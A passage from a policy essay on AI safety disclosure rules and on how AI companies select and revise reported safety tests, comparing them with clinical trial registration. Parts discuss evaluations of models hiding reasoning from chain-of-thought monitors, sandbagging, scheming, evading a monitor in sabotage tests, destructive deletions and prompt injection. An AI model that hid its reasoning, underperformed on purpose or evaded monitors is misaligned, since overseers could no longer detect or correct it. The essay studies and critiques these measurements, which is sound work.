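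Companies replaced nine files while keeping the same version label or web address, mostly to correct trivial errors. But in one of them, Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. A duty to list changes would therefore have to apply to any change in the file, whatever the company calls it.

The duty would probably make quiet weakening rarer, but it might also discourage precise commitments, because companies would have to list each change to them and vague promises seldom need revising. New York's requirement for detail could offset this if the regulator enforces it. The AI Office already receives each signatory's updates, so it could calculate the rate of silent revisions without a new law.

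### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Supporters of SB 53 answer complaints that the frameworks are vague and easy to change by pointing out that lawmakers don't yet fully understand AI's risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act before they understand the risks, but that serious harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government then checks the claims and uses what it learns to write better rules.

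On this view, the law should be judged by the rules that follow it, so it has not failed if the first frameworks leave research methods unchanged. But the first laws that followed could hardly have drawn on its results. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before SB 53 had taken effect, and Illinois acted after only six months. Illinois did add audits, a serious attempt to provide the verification that SB 53 leaves mainly to government officials and protected whistleblowers.

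Zhu's study used published frameworks to find a specific flaw and propose a remedy, which is the kind of learning Ziosi and co-authors hope for. But companies had published most of those documents voluntarily, so little of the credit belongs to the law. Most of what SB 53 adds is confidential, namely the incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. California's first public report on incidents, with details anonymised and combined, is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. Before then, officials may learn a good deal that outside researchers can't examine.

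The quality of the evidence also depends on what companies write. If binding promises encourage vague wording, the state will learn little about which methods work. The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make, and this choice may matter most for research methods. The report's contributors know the field closely, and some have since moved to organisations with a stake in that choice. One writer now works at Anthropic, an adviser at OpenAI, and another writer at the California office that receives the confidential reports.

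Court cases would also provide evidence, because a ruling on a framework's wording would show companies how much a vague promise protects them. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case. In the EU, the Commission's power to request information, demand access to models or recall them was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

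SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so a ruling could also settle when a company has to justify changes to its framework. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the framework that xAI published on 30 June 2026, 24 of which loosened existing commitments, and found no changelog, announcement or other explanation. If the duty covers xAI and the revision as a whole was material, the company had 30 days to publish a justification. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of a violation, and the search may have missed a justification, which the attorney general's office could check quickly.

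## The safety tests that companies choose to report

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results when they release a model, but the developers choose the tests. Each published score depends on at least four choices: which danger to test for, which test to use, how hard the testers try to draw out the behaviour (elicitation), and whether the model's safeguards are on.

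Suppose a company tests whether its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus by asking it 100 laboratory questions. The company has trained the model to refuse such questions, and its product has a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Without the refusal training, the model answers 40 questions correctly at the first attempt, and 70 with tools and many attempts. The trained model refuses four times out of five, which leaves 8 correct answers, and the filter blocks nine out of ten of those. A single attempt at one of the 40 questions therefore succeeds 2% of the time. If attempts are independent, a user who tries each of the 40 questions fifty times has a 64% chance of success on each (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and gets about 25 correct answers.

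| How the company tests the model | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No refusal training or filter, tools and many attempts | 70 |
| No refusal training or filter, one attempt | 40 |
| Refusal training, no filter, one attempt | 8 |
| Refusal training and filter, one attempt | About 1 |
| Refusal training and filter, fifty attempts | About 25 |

All five results are true of the same model. The first shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and the last two show what customers could do. Readers need the score of 70 to see how much depends on the filter, and the score of 1 to judge whether the product is safe to sell.

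FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, examined leading companies' safety disclosures in 2025. It found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without safeguards, did not use standardised methods, and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy. It recommended requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, standardising the methods, and setting minimum requirements for public reports. Governments could then see how dangerous a model is without its safeguards, but the public would still depend on what the company chose to publish.

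The way refusals are counted can change a model's score substantially. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80%. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% if refusals counted as wrong answers, well below the baseline, and 83.8% if they counted as right ones, slightly above it. OpenAI was already applying its safeguards for high biological capability, so the scoring method made no practical difference, but it could have for a model near the threshold for those safeguards.

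Elicitation is harder for outsiders to judge. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that outside tests sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than a company's own tests do. It asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains why the company used different reasoning settings for different tests. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest setting, because that covers the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both reasons are sensible, but readers learn less about how safely the model behaves when it reasons at length.

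The way a company builds a test can also favour a new model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and noted that earlier models did worse partly because the prompts had been designed to beat them. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests, independently of each other. If the company builds a test from the requests on which the older model failed, the older model fails every time and the newer one only 10% of the time, although they are equally safe. OpenAI took half of its prompts from an attacking program that it had not used to make training data. Those prompts help to show whether Astra can resist new attacks, but they don't make the comparison with older models fair.

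### When a safety score mostly measures capability

A company can also choose a safety test on which any more capable model would do better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this problem after greenwashing. The term means presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first scored models on capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the standardised scores in a table, *B*, with a row for each model, and found the weighting of benchmarks, PC₁, that spread out the models' combined scores the most. A model's capability score is its row of *B* multiplied by PC₁. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the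 capability ranking.

MT-Bench, which grades how well a model handles a conversation, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so these supposed measures of alignment behaved much like tests of capability. A company could raise its alignment score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

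If a safety test's scores correlate highly with capability, a better score is poor evidence of work on safety in particular. The improvement may still be real, since a more capable model may well cause fewer accidents. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. Ren and colleagues asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation, which would at least help readers see when a score mainly tracks capability.

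The safety tests in recent system cards are mostly more specific than the two benchmarks, which measure whether people like a model's answers. For example, OpenAI's cards now report whether a model deletes a user's work or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. But a specific test can still make a model look better than it is, as the debate over one of OpenAI's newer measures shows.

### A score introduced when it looked good

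In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting chain-of-thought controllability, which is how often a model can change its written reasoning when told to. A low score is better, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't hide misbehaviour from a monitor that reads it. The test suite, CoT-Control, combines more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. In one example from *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper that introduced the suite, a model must think through a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this 5% of the time.

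GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model released with a score for how well it can control its own reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it controlled 0.3% of reasoning passages that were 10,000 characters long. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a range across models from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 0.3% looks excellent beside that range partly because long reasoning is harder to control, and the range covers each model's reasoning at whatever length it wrote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also an old model by then. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* puts the highest score of any current leading model it tested at 15.4%.

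OpenAI's title already tells readers how to interpret the result. The company also had reason to expect good scores later, because one small model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning in its study. The measure is also a proxy. It tests whether a model can follow a user's harmless instruction, while the danger is that a model with its own bad aims will hide them.

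OpenAI then quoted the score at a different length in each of the next two cards.

| Length of reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 characters (GPT-5.4 card) | 0.2% | 0.3% | | |
| 50,000 characters (GPT-5.5 card) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | |
| About 5,000 tokens (GPT-5.6 card) | | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than GPT-5.2 at 10,000 characters but better at 50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) could describe a steady improvement over three models at the longer length, but the shorter length would not have shown an improvement between the first two. The differences are tiny, and OpenAI did not conceal the scores at other lengths, since each card plots them. But journalists tend to repeat the number given in the text, as The Decoder did in March.

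In March, OpenAI promised to report the score for its future leading models, and it did so even when the results got worse. This is the best evidence that it was not just picking a flattering number. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI disclosed that Sol had more control than its predecessors on all five sets of problems, and said it was investigating why. It left one type of instruction out of the results "for technical reasons", which it did not explain. The score rose much further with Astra. Forkast reported an increase from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra and called it an improvement, although a higher score is worse. The 16.1% is about twelve times the figure in Sol's own card, so OpenAI must have calculated the two in different ways.

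OpenAI thus chose a measure that suited the company and kept using it after it no longer did. The score also seems to have influenced OpenAI's research, since the company's November study of monitorability relied partly on it. OpenAI still released Astra despite the score.

Adoption elsewhere has been clearest among researchers. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026), a study of why controllability is low, used tasks from CoT-Control and compared twelve models. The score's inventors had recommended that other leading developers measure it too, but there is little sign that these companies regularly report it in their system cards. Anthropic has instead reported how well its models evade a monitor in a sabotage test called SHADE-Arena. That measure is closer to the danger, but it can't be compared with OpenAI's percentages.

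A rival might hesitate to adopt a score that could raise awkward questions about its training. In a discussion of Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, one of them guessed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored so high because Anthropic had put training pressure on its reasoning. The guess fits what Anthropic disclosed about its earlier models in the Haiku 4.5 card. If it is right, outsiders can use this score to learn something about a company's training that the company had not published.

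### How OpenAI's monitoring tests changed

Controllability is one score. OpenAI's larger set of monitorability tests has changed with nearly every recent system card, and the changes are easy to follow because OpenAI explained most of them.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues announced in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI had added results from the full set of tests to existing cards, going back to the 2025 cards for o3 and GPT-5. They hoped that other developers would use the public tests to report the same scores. Adding results to old cards made it harder to report tests selectively, because readers could see how earlier models had done on tests that OpenAI might later drop.

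OpenAI announced the first removals in the updated GPT-5.4 card. GPT-5.4 had done substantially worse than GPT-5 on two of the 13 tests then in the set, Anti-Scheming and Memory. OpenAI's staff read individual cases and concluded that much of the decline probably came from faults in the tests. In Anti-Scheming, the monitor looked for anything suspicious, while a separate grader looked for one specific kind of misconduct, so the two could disagree even when the monitor had read the reasoning correctly. In Memory, the model often used a planted hint in its reasoning without the grader detecting any effect on the answer. OpenAI said it would drop both tests until it had better versions. By the time it published the GPT-5.5 card, it had also stopped using them internally.

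At about the same time, OpenAI changed how it selected cases in tests that plant a hint. These tests run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and compare how often the behaviour of interest occurs. The old rule kept every problem where the behaviour occurred more often with the hint. But even when the hint has no effect, this happens by chance in about half of the problems, and the monitor then gets a poor score for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

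Under the new rule, OpenAI uses 18 of the runs on each side to decide whether the effect is large enough (more than 1.96 times its standard error) and calculates the monitor's score from the remaining 12. Using separate runs matters because a problem that passes by chance in the first group probably won't show the same effect by chance in the second. When Guan and colleagues applied the rule to a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), an apparent drop late in training disappeared because too few problems still showed a real effect.

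Both changes removed results that made OpenAI's models look harder to monitor. The statistical argument for the second change is strong, and outsiders can check it with the published code. The first depends more on OpenAI's interpretation of its own cases, and OpenAI admitted it couldn't fully rule out another explanation for the Memory result. OpenAI also seems to have checked unfavorable results more closely than favorable ones. The same card reports that GPT-5.4 became easier to monitor on a group of impossible tasks, but doesn't describe a similar search for faults in that test. If a company corrects only the errors that lower its scores, its average score will rise even if every correction is right.

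Later cards count in OpenAI's favour. GPT-5.5 did worse on two tests about health questions. After reading the cases, OpenAI said both declines were genuine and kept the tests. The GPT-5.6 card added three tests and reported a drop on one of them, though OpenAI said the drop was very uncertain because each data point rested on only two to five cases. OpenAI also examined a large gain on a test of destructive actions and found that Sol described its planned deletions more openly.

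OpenAI explained less about its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The GPT-5.4 card covers attacks through connectors (links to services such as email) and through function calls. The model had improved against connector attacks but become slightly worse against function-call attacks. OpenAI also warned in the card that both tests used data split from its training data, so the results are weak evidence about new attacks. The next card mentions only connectors, gives no reason for the narrower scope, and omits the warning. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the tests with a stronger automated attacker, and in the Astra card it said it had retired the old ones because recent models did almost perfectly on them. The stronger attacker was an improvement, but readers have reason to ask why the function-call test disappeared just after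 a slightly worse result.

### Three years of the Transparency Index

Outsiders can try to influence what companies report by scoring them on it. The best-known attempt is an annual index of how much AI companies disclose, which academic researchers began in 2023. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as stating how much computing power it used for training.

| Year | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
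|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents that the researchers collected |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, and the researchers' own search for six |

These averages suggest that public scoring raised disclosure for a year, and that companies then returned to their earlier practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall as a reversal of the progress made in 2024.

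The first half of that story has good support. In 2024, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, much of it in reports they wrote for the index. Some also set up internal processes for preparing such reports. They probably would not have published all this at the same time if nobody had asked. But part of the rise is due to the new procedure, because in 2023 companies were not asked to fill in the gaps beforehand.

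The second half is less certain, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said that later editions would adapt them as the field changed. Updating them keeps the index relevant but makes its scores a poor guide to change over time, so an average of 41 on the new indicators does not mean that companies were about as open as in 2023. The 2025 edition also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI scored 14.

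The fall can't be due entirely to new companies, since Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, which could be due to the harder indicators alone. AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a company becoming less open. It disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Yet its total score was 66, up from 25 in 2023. Scoring the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators would show how much of the general decline was real.

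The pressure also seems to affect companies unevenly. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask for such details. Grossman's theory would roughly predict this, since these companies have buyers who notice missing information.

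A company can score high on the index without testing its models well. Most companies in the index published results on capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This overlap matters because a model that has already seen the questions can do well on a test without being safer or more capable.

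### Telling selection from good judgement

Companies have good reasons to change their tests. A test cannot distinguish between models once they all score 99%, and a new danger needs a new test. But a company that swaps tests to hide bad results can give the same reasons, much as researchers running drug trials can find reasons to switch the outcome they report.

Committing to a list of tests before anyone sees the results would help most. OpenAI did something like this for one biochemistry test, deciding in advance that a jump of 30% between models would call for further investigation. GPT-5.5 improved by 1.35 percentage points. A threshold chosen afterwards would have been much less useful, because a company can make almost any result look small. In September, OpenAI also added a note to the Astra card identifying the alignment tests it had built after training. A test built after training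 can't have shaped that training, but a company that already knows how its model behaves may find it easier to build a test the model will pass.

When a company replaces a test, it can run the old and new versions on the same models. OpenAI did this with HealthBench, a test of health advice that rewarded long answers. It introduced a correction for length, applied it to earlier models and published both sets of scores. Of the five models compared in the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 had the highest uncorrected score (64.2) and the lowest corrected score (50.9). The correction also narrowed GPT-5.5's gap behind the original GPT-5 from 4.7 points to 1.2. A reader who suspects OpenAI's motive for the correction can use the uncorrected scores instead.

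If rules fixed the list too rigidly, companies would keep running tests that are no longer informative, and they would know years ahead what to train for. A company could instead publish its list shortly before final testing, add tests freely, and report results one last time for any test it wants to drop. Outsiders could then check whether the dropped tests had worse results than the ones it kept. This pattern wouldn't prove bad faith, because faulty tests also tend to produce odd results, but it would help outsiders decide what to investigate.

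California's rules could support such a list if companies put it in their safety frameworks. Dropping an important test might then count as a material modification, which the company would have to justify. But as with other binding promises, companies would have a reason to name as few tests as possible, since the rule would bind them only to the tests they name. Companies already differ in how much they report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, found much in Anthropic's system cards that was missing from OpenAI's.

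## Drug trials: compulsory registration and results

For about twenty years, drug companies have had to commit to their test plans in advance. A company planning a clinical trial, which tests a treatment on people, enters the plan in a public register at about the time it recruits the first patient, and later posts the results there. The register combines practice disclosure with outcome disclosure, so an outsider can check whether the company reported what it had planned to measure. Researchers have also compared thousands of trials from before and after rule changes, which is far more evidence than is yet available for AI.

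### How the American rules grew

In 1997, Congress first required researchers to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, opened the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, to the public in February 2000. An entry describes the trial's purpose, design and patients, and names its primary outcome. This is the main measurement the researchers will use to judge the treatment, such as the number of deaths within five years. Other planned measurements are secondary outcomes.

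Medical journals then got many more trials onto the register. From 2005, member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would publish a trial only if researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, reports that new registrations rose from about 30 a week to 220.

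In 2007, Congress extended compulsory registration to trials from Phase 2 onward. Phase 1 trials check a drug's safety, usually on fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 trials test whether it works on several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials try to confirm this on up to 3,000. Under the 2007 law, companies also had to post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the main data, or risk a fine of $10,000 a day. But the law exempted drugs that the FDA never approved, so a company could abandon a failed drug without publishing its trial results. The deadlines were vaguely worded, and the authorities did not enforce them.

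A further rule, which took effect in January 2017, removed the exemption for unapproved drugs. It also requires companies to state exactly how and when they will measure each outcome, and to submit the full trial protocol and statistical analysis plan, though they don't have to provide the analysis plan when they first register.

### Why the plan has to come first

Suppose a company tests a useless drug against a placebo and measures twenty outcomes. By convention, a difference between the two groups is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* outcomes is significant is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for five outcomes and 64% for twenty. A company that can choose its primary outcome after seeing the data will usually have a significant result to report, but if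 it has to name that outcome beforehand, the probability falls to 5%.

Real outcomes are related, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Researchers can also combine several outcomes into one, leave out some patients, or stop measuring at a convenient time. A plan made in advance limits these choices only if it covers them.

Researchers can also edit a plan on ClinicalTrials.gov at any time. The site keeps every earlier version, though *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) notes that it doesn't display them prominently. If researchers change the primary outcome halfway through a trial, critics can find a dated record of the change with a few clicks.

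### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration matters. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

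Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterward, they could have claimed success in almost half of the trials, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. A drug is less likely to show a benefit when it is compared with an effective treatment than with a placebo, but 64% of the later trials used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies helped to fund, or supplied the medicines for, at least 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made good results more common. Better-run trials should also have made a real benefit easier to detect.

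Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because all the registered trials are recent, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the difference, and their result may not apply to trials run by companies.

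The dates in their tables show that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, some of them in the early 1990s. The researchers running those trials could hardly have designed them with a public register in mind. If registration made the difference, it probably worked mainly by restricting what researchers could report at the end.

*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that only 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. That rate is well below the one Kaplan and Irvin found for the earlier trials but well above the one they found for the later trials.

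### Results just over the line

Decker and Ottaviani could better separate registration from the passage of time because they compared trials within the register. They divided 4,810 drug trials with posted results by whether the researchers had registered by the start date or only afterward. A result's *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and a result counts as significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. If researchers adjust their analysis until the result is significant, or hide results that aren't, an unusual number of published results should have *p*-values just below 0.05.

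To make such a bulge easier to see, they converted each *p*-value into a score, *z* = −Φ⁻¹(*p*/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A *p*-value of 0.05 becomes a *z* of 1.96. The number of primary outcomes jumped at 1.96 among trials registered late, but not among trials registered in advance. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, as expected if researchers manipulate mainly the results that decide whether a trial has succeeded.

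The difference remained when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor, so it can't be explained only by careful companies registering on time. But a sponsor might still register its best-planned trials first, in which case early registration would reflect good work rather than cause it.

Other studies found less effect from registration. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined acupuncture trials and found that 53% of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones reported a significant primary outcome. Decker and Ottaviani also cite a study of economics experiments in which registration alone made no difference to signs of manipulation, but a complete analysis plan did. If this also holds in medicine, the detail in the plan matters more than registering it.

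Even where registration works, it may change little about the trials themselves. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that had different funders but tested the same psychiatric drugs. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's manufacturer paid for, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the study, drugs looked 49% more effective when their manufacturers were involved in the trial.

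Differences in trial length, dose and patients explained only about 4% of this gap, although the estimate is imprecise and the share could be as high as 45%. Unpublished trials explained most of the gap. Companies had run their trials in much the same way as everyone else and then published the ones that went well. The gap shrank after journals began requiring registration in 2005, but norms about publishing results were changing at the same time. Oostrom's findings suggest that registration improved what doctors could read more than it improved research methods.

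### Outcomes that change anyway

Many researchers still depart from their registered plans. *Prevalence of prospective registration and primary outcome discrepancies* examined 69 trials registered in advance, drawn from a sample of trials published in 2024. In 24 of them (35%), the primary outcome in the article differed substantively from the registered one. Another 37 had no such difference, and the other eight could not be compared because the outcome was missing from the article or too vague in the register. Some of the changes may have had good reasons, such as a measurement that proved impractical.

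The true rate of outcome switching could be higher. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues point out in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Changes to Prespecified Trial Outcomes* that most such studies compare the article only with the latest version of the register entry. If a researcher switches outcomes and then edits the entry to match, the switch can be found only by reading earlier versions.

The 2024 sample also contained 60 trials without advance registration, and 24 of those appeared in journals whose instructions required it. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covered 362 trials in journals on digestive and liver diseases. Researchers had registered 249 of them (69%) in advance. The share registered at all did not change significantly between 2017 and 2021.

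The journal editors' committee used to list the journals that said they followed its recommendations. According to metaresearch.nl's *Registration in Clinical Trials*, it had stopped by April 2025, because many of them didn't really follow the recommendations and the committee found it hard to check. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that adopt policies to gain legitimacy without fully carrying them out. Adopting the policy makes a journal more respectable, but enforcing it would mean turning away articles the journal wants to publish.

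### Who posts the results

For years, the duty to post results had little force. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) cites a 2012 analysis of 5,600 trials that found results for only 22% of them two years after they ended. *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, a paper from the campaign group UAEM, reports that by 2024 the FDA had left $62 billion in possible fines uncollected and almost 5,000 trials were still missing their results.

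Companies nevertheless reported more after the 2017 rule. Cunningham and colleagues compared company trials from 2010 to 2016 with those from 2017 to 2019.

| Company trials | 2010–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 results public within two years, all trials | 68% | 78% |
| Phase 2 results public within two years, unsuccessful trials | 60% | 75% |
| Phase 2 results public within two years, successful trials | 85% | 92% |
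| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials with a follow-up trial within a year | Almost 70% | Under 50% |
| Active sites in a Phase 2 cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Under 4 |

Many of the additional reports appeared at or just after the one-year deadline, and most of those concerned unsuccessful trials. This timing makes the rule a likely cause. A clear deadline and the threat of a fine seem to have changed behaviour even though the government hardly ever imposed one. Companies usually published the results of successful trials without much pressure, which confirms part of Grossman's argument. But 40% of the unsuccessful trials before 2017 had no published results after two years, so withholding results evidently didn't hurt their sponsors enough to make them publish.

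Competition is one reason companies don't report trial results. The drug maker Merck learned from its own trials that its painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks years before it withdrew the drug. Kao writes that Merck held back the findings because it feared an unfavourable comparison with a rival's drug, Celebrex. Kao tested whether this is a general pattern by looking at what companies did after the FDA approved a promising competitor for the same disease. The exact date of an approval is hard to predict, so an approval works somewhat like a random increase in competition. After such an approval, companies were 13% less likely to report their results.

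Kao also found that competition made companies less likely to design trials that would produce information useful to rivals. The fear of helping competitors affected how companies designed trials as well as what they reported. This finding is about competition rather than disclosure laws, but a law that makes secrecy harder would give companies a stronger reason to design trials this way.

Researchers disagree about who reports least. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored*, a summary of Kao's work, states that companies disclose less than public institutions. Cunningham and colleagues found the opposite for Phase 2 trials. Before 2017, about 20% of those without a company sponsor had public results within two years, and afterward about 60% did. The two studies used different samples and sources, and Kao also counted journal articles and conference papers,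 where academics are especially likely to present their work.

### Waiting for a rival's result

The 2017 rule may also have slowed research, because a company that expects to read its rivals' results has a reason to let them run trials first. Cunningham and colleagues set out this reasoning in a model with two companies and two periods. Economists have also studied the problem in oil and gas exploration.

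Each company's drug succeeds with probability *p*, and ρ measures how closely the two drugs' results are linked. The company's own chance of success rises to ρ + (1 − ρ)*p* if the rival's drug succeeds and falls to (1 − ρ)*p* if the rival's drug fails. Suppose a trial costs $18 million, a successful drug earns $100 million, *p* is 30% and ρ is 0.5. Starting now is worth $12 million on average (0.3 × 100 − 18). The company could instead wait a year while the rival runs its trial, but the delay would reduce the value of whatever it does next by a tenth.

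If the rival publishes a success, the company's chance of success is 65% and its own trial is worth $47 million. If the rival publishes a failure, the chance is 15% and the trial isn't worth its cost, so the company doesn't run it. If the rival always publishes, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 47, or $12.7 million. If the rival never publishes, the company learns nothing and waiting is worth 0.9 × 12, or $10.8 million. If rivals publish half of their results, waiting is worth $11.7 million, less than the $12 million from starting now, so the company starts now. If they publish 80%, waiting is worth $12.3 million and the company waits. If both companies wait, neither learns anything from the other.

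The lower half of the table fits this account. Companies spent longer on Phase 2 trials, were slower to follow up Phase 1 trials, and ran their cancer trials at fewer hospitals and clinics. These are before-and-after comparisons, so rising costs or new technology could have contributed. Companies also began to slow down slightly in 2015 and 2016, after the government announced the rule but before it applied.

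Two further findings strengthen the case that disclosure caused the slowdown. First, universities and other sponsors outside industry had to follow the same rule and posted far more results, but their trials slowed little or not at all. If paperwork had caused the delay, it should have delayed them too. Second, after 2017, companies were slower to complete a cancer trial when more trials of related drugs had ended but had no posted results yet. The average chance of completing a trial in a given month was 1.8%, and it was about 0.6 percentage points lower when there were 2.7 times as many such trials. Before 2017, pending results did not clearly slow companies' trials.

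*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2007 law had already had a similar effect. The study followed 6,537 company projects on new drugs between 2002 and 2012. In an average year, companies suspended 11% of their projects. After the law, the rate was 4.7 percentage points higher, allowing for differences between the companies and projects.

Hsu and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to separate the law's effect from those of the financial crisis and other events. Academic researchers had been disclosing their trials since the journals adopted their new policy, so the law revealed less about diseases that academics studied heavily and more about those that companies dominated. Suspensions rose more in the diseases that companies dominated. The estimate implies that the rise was 2.7 percentage points larger for a disease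 with only company projects than for one with only academic projects. Companies also began fewer new projects in the areas where the law revealed more, by 6.5% for each increase of 20 percentage points in the companies' share of projects.

Before the law, companies were less likely to give up a project when rivals abandoned theirs, presumably because they then faced less competition. Afterward, they were more likely to give up when rivals did, especially if they had made little recent progress. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the companies were learning from the details of their rivals' failures.

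One problem with this explanation is that, until 2017, companies didn't have to post results for drugs the FDA had never approved, including many of the failures from which rivals had most to learn. Companies could still have learned from failed trials of approved drugs and from results that others posted voluntarily. Hsu and colleagues also considered whether the law had simply deterred fraud, which would make weak projects harder to continue. They found the same effects among companies with little sign of fraud, but couldn't completely rule out deterrence as the explanation.

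Abandoning a project can be a good decision. After the law, companies in the more affected areas matched their investments more closely to their opportunities, and their drugs led to fewer reports of serious harm. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, however, some secrecy can be better for society than full disclosure if patients lose enough from waiting longer for drugs that work.

### More trials of old drugs

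Wang's *Learning from Failure* reports a seemingly contradictory result. After the government extended the disclosure requirement to unapproved products, companies and other researchers began more trials. The increase appeared a year later and persisted. It came from trials of existing drugs, not novel ones, which Wang interprets as a "fast-follow" strategy.

The findings are compatible if disclosure changed which trials people run. Hsu and colleagues counted projects on new drugs, while Cunningham and colleagues measured how long trials took and how soon companies continued work on unapproved drugs. A company could delay its next novel drug and test an old one for a new use, which is cheaper and less risky. The total number of trials would then rise while new drugs arrived more slowly.

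Cunningham and colleagues also found that a company was less likely to begin a Phase 2 trial after the failure of a rival's drug that worked by the same biological mechanism, because its own drug would probably fail for the same reason. But it was more likely to begin one after a rival's drug for the same group of diseases failed, because the market was still open. A company that already had a drug with a different mechanism would thus have good reason to begin a trial after a competitor's failure was published.

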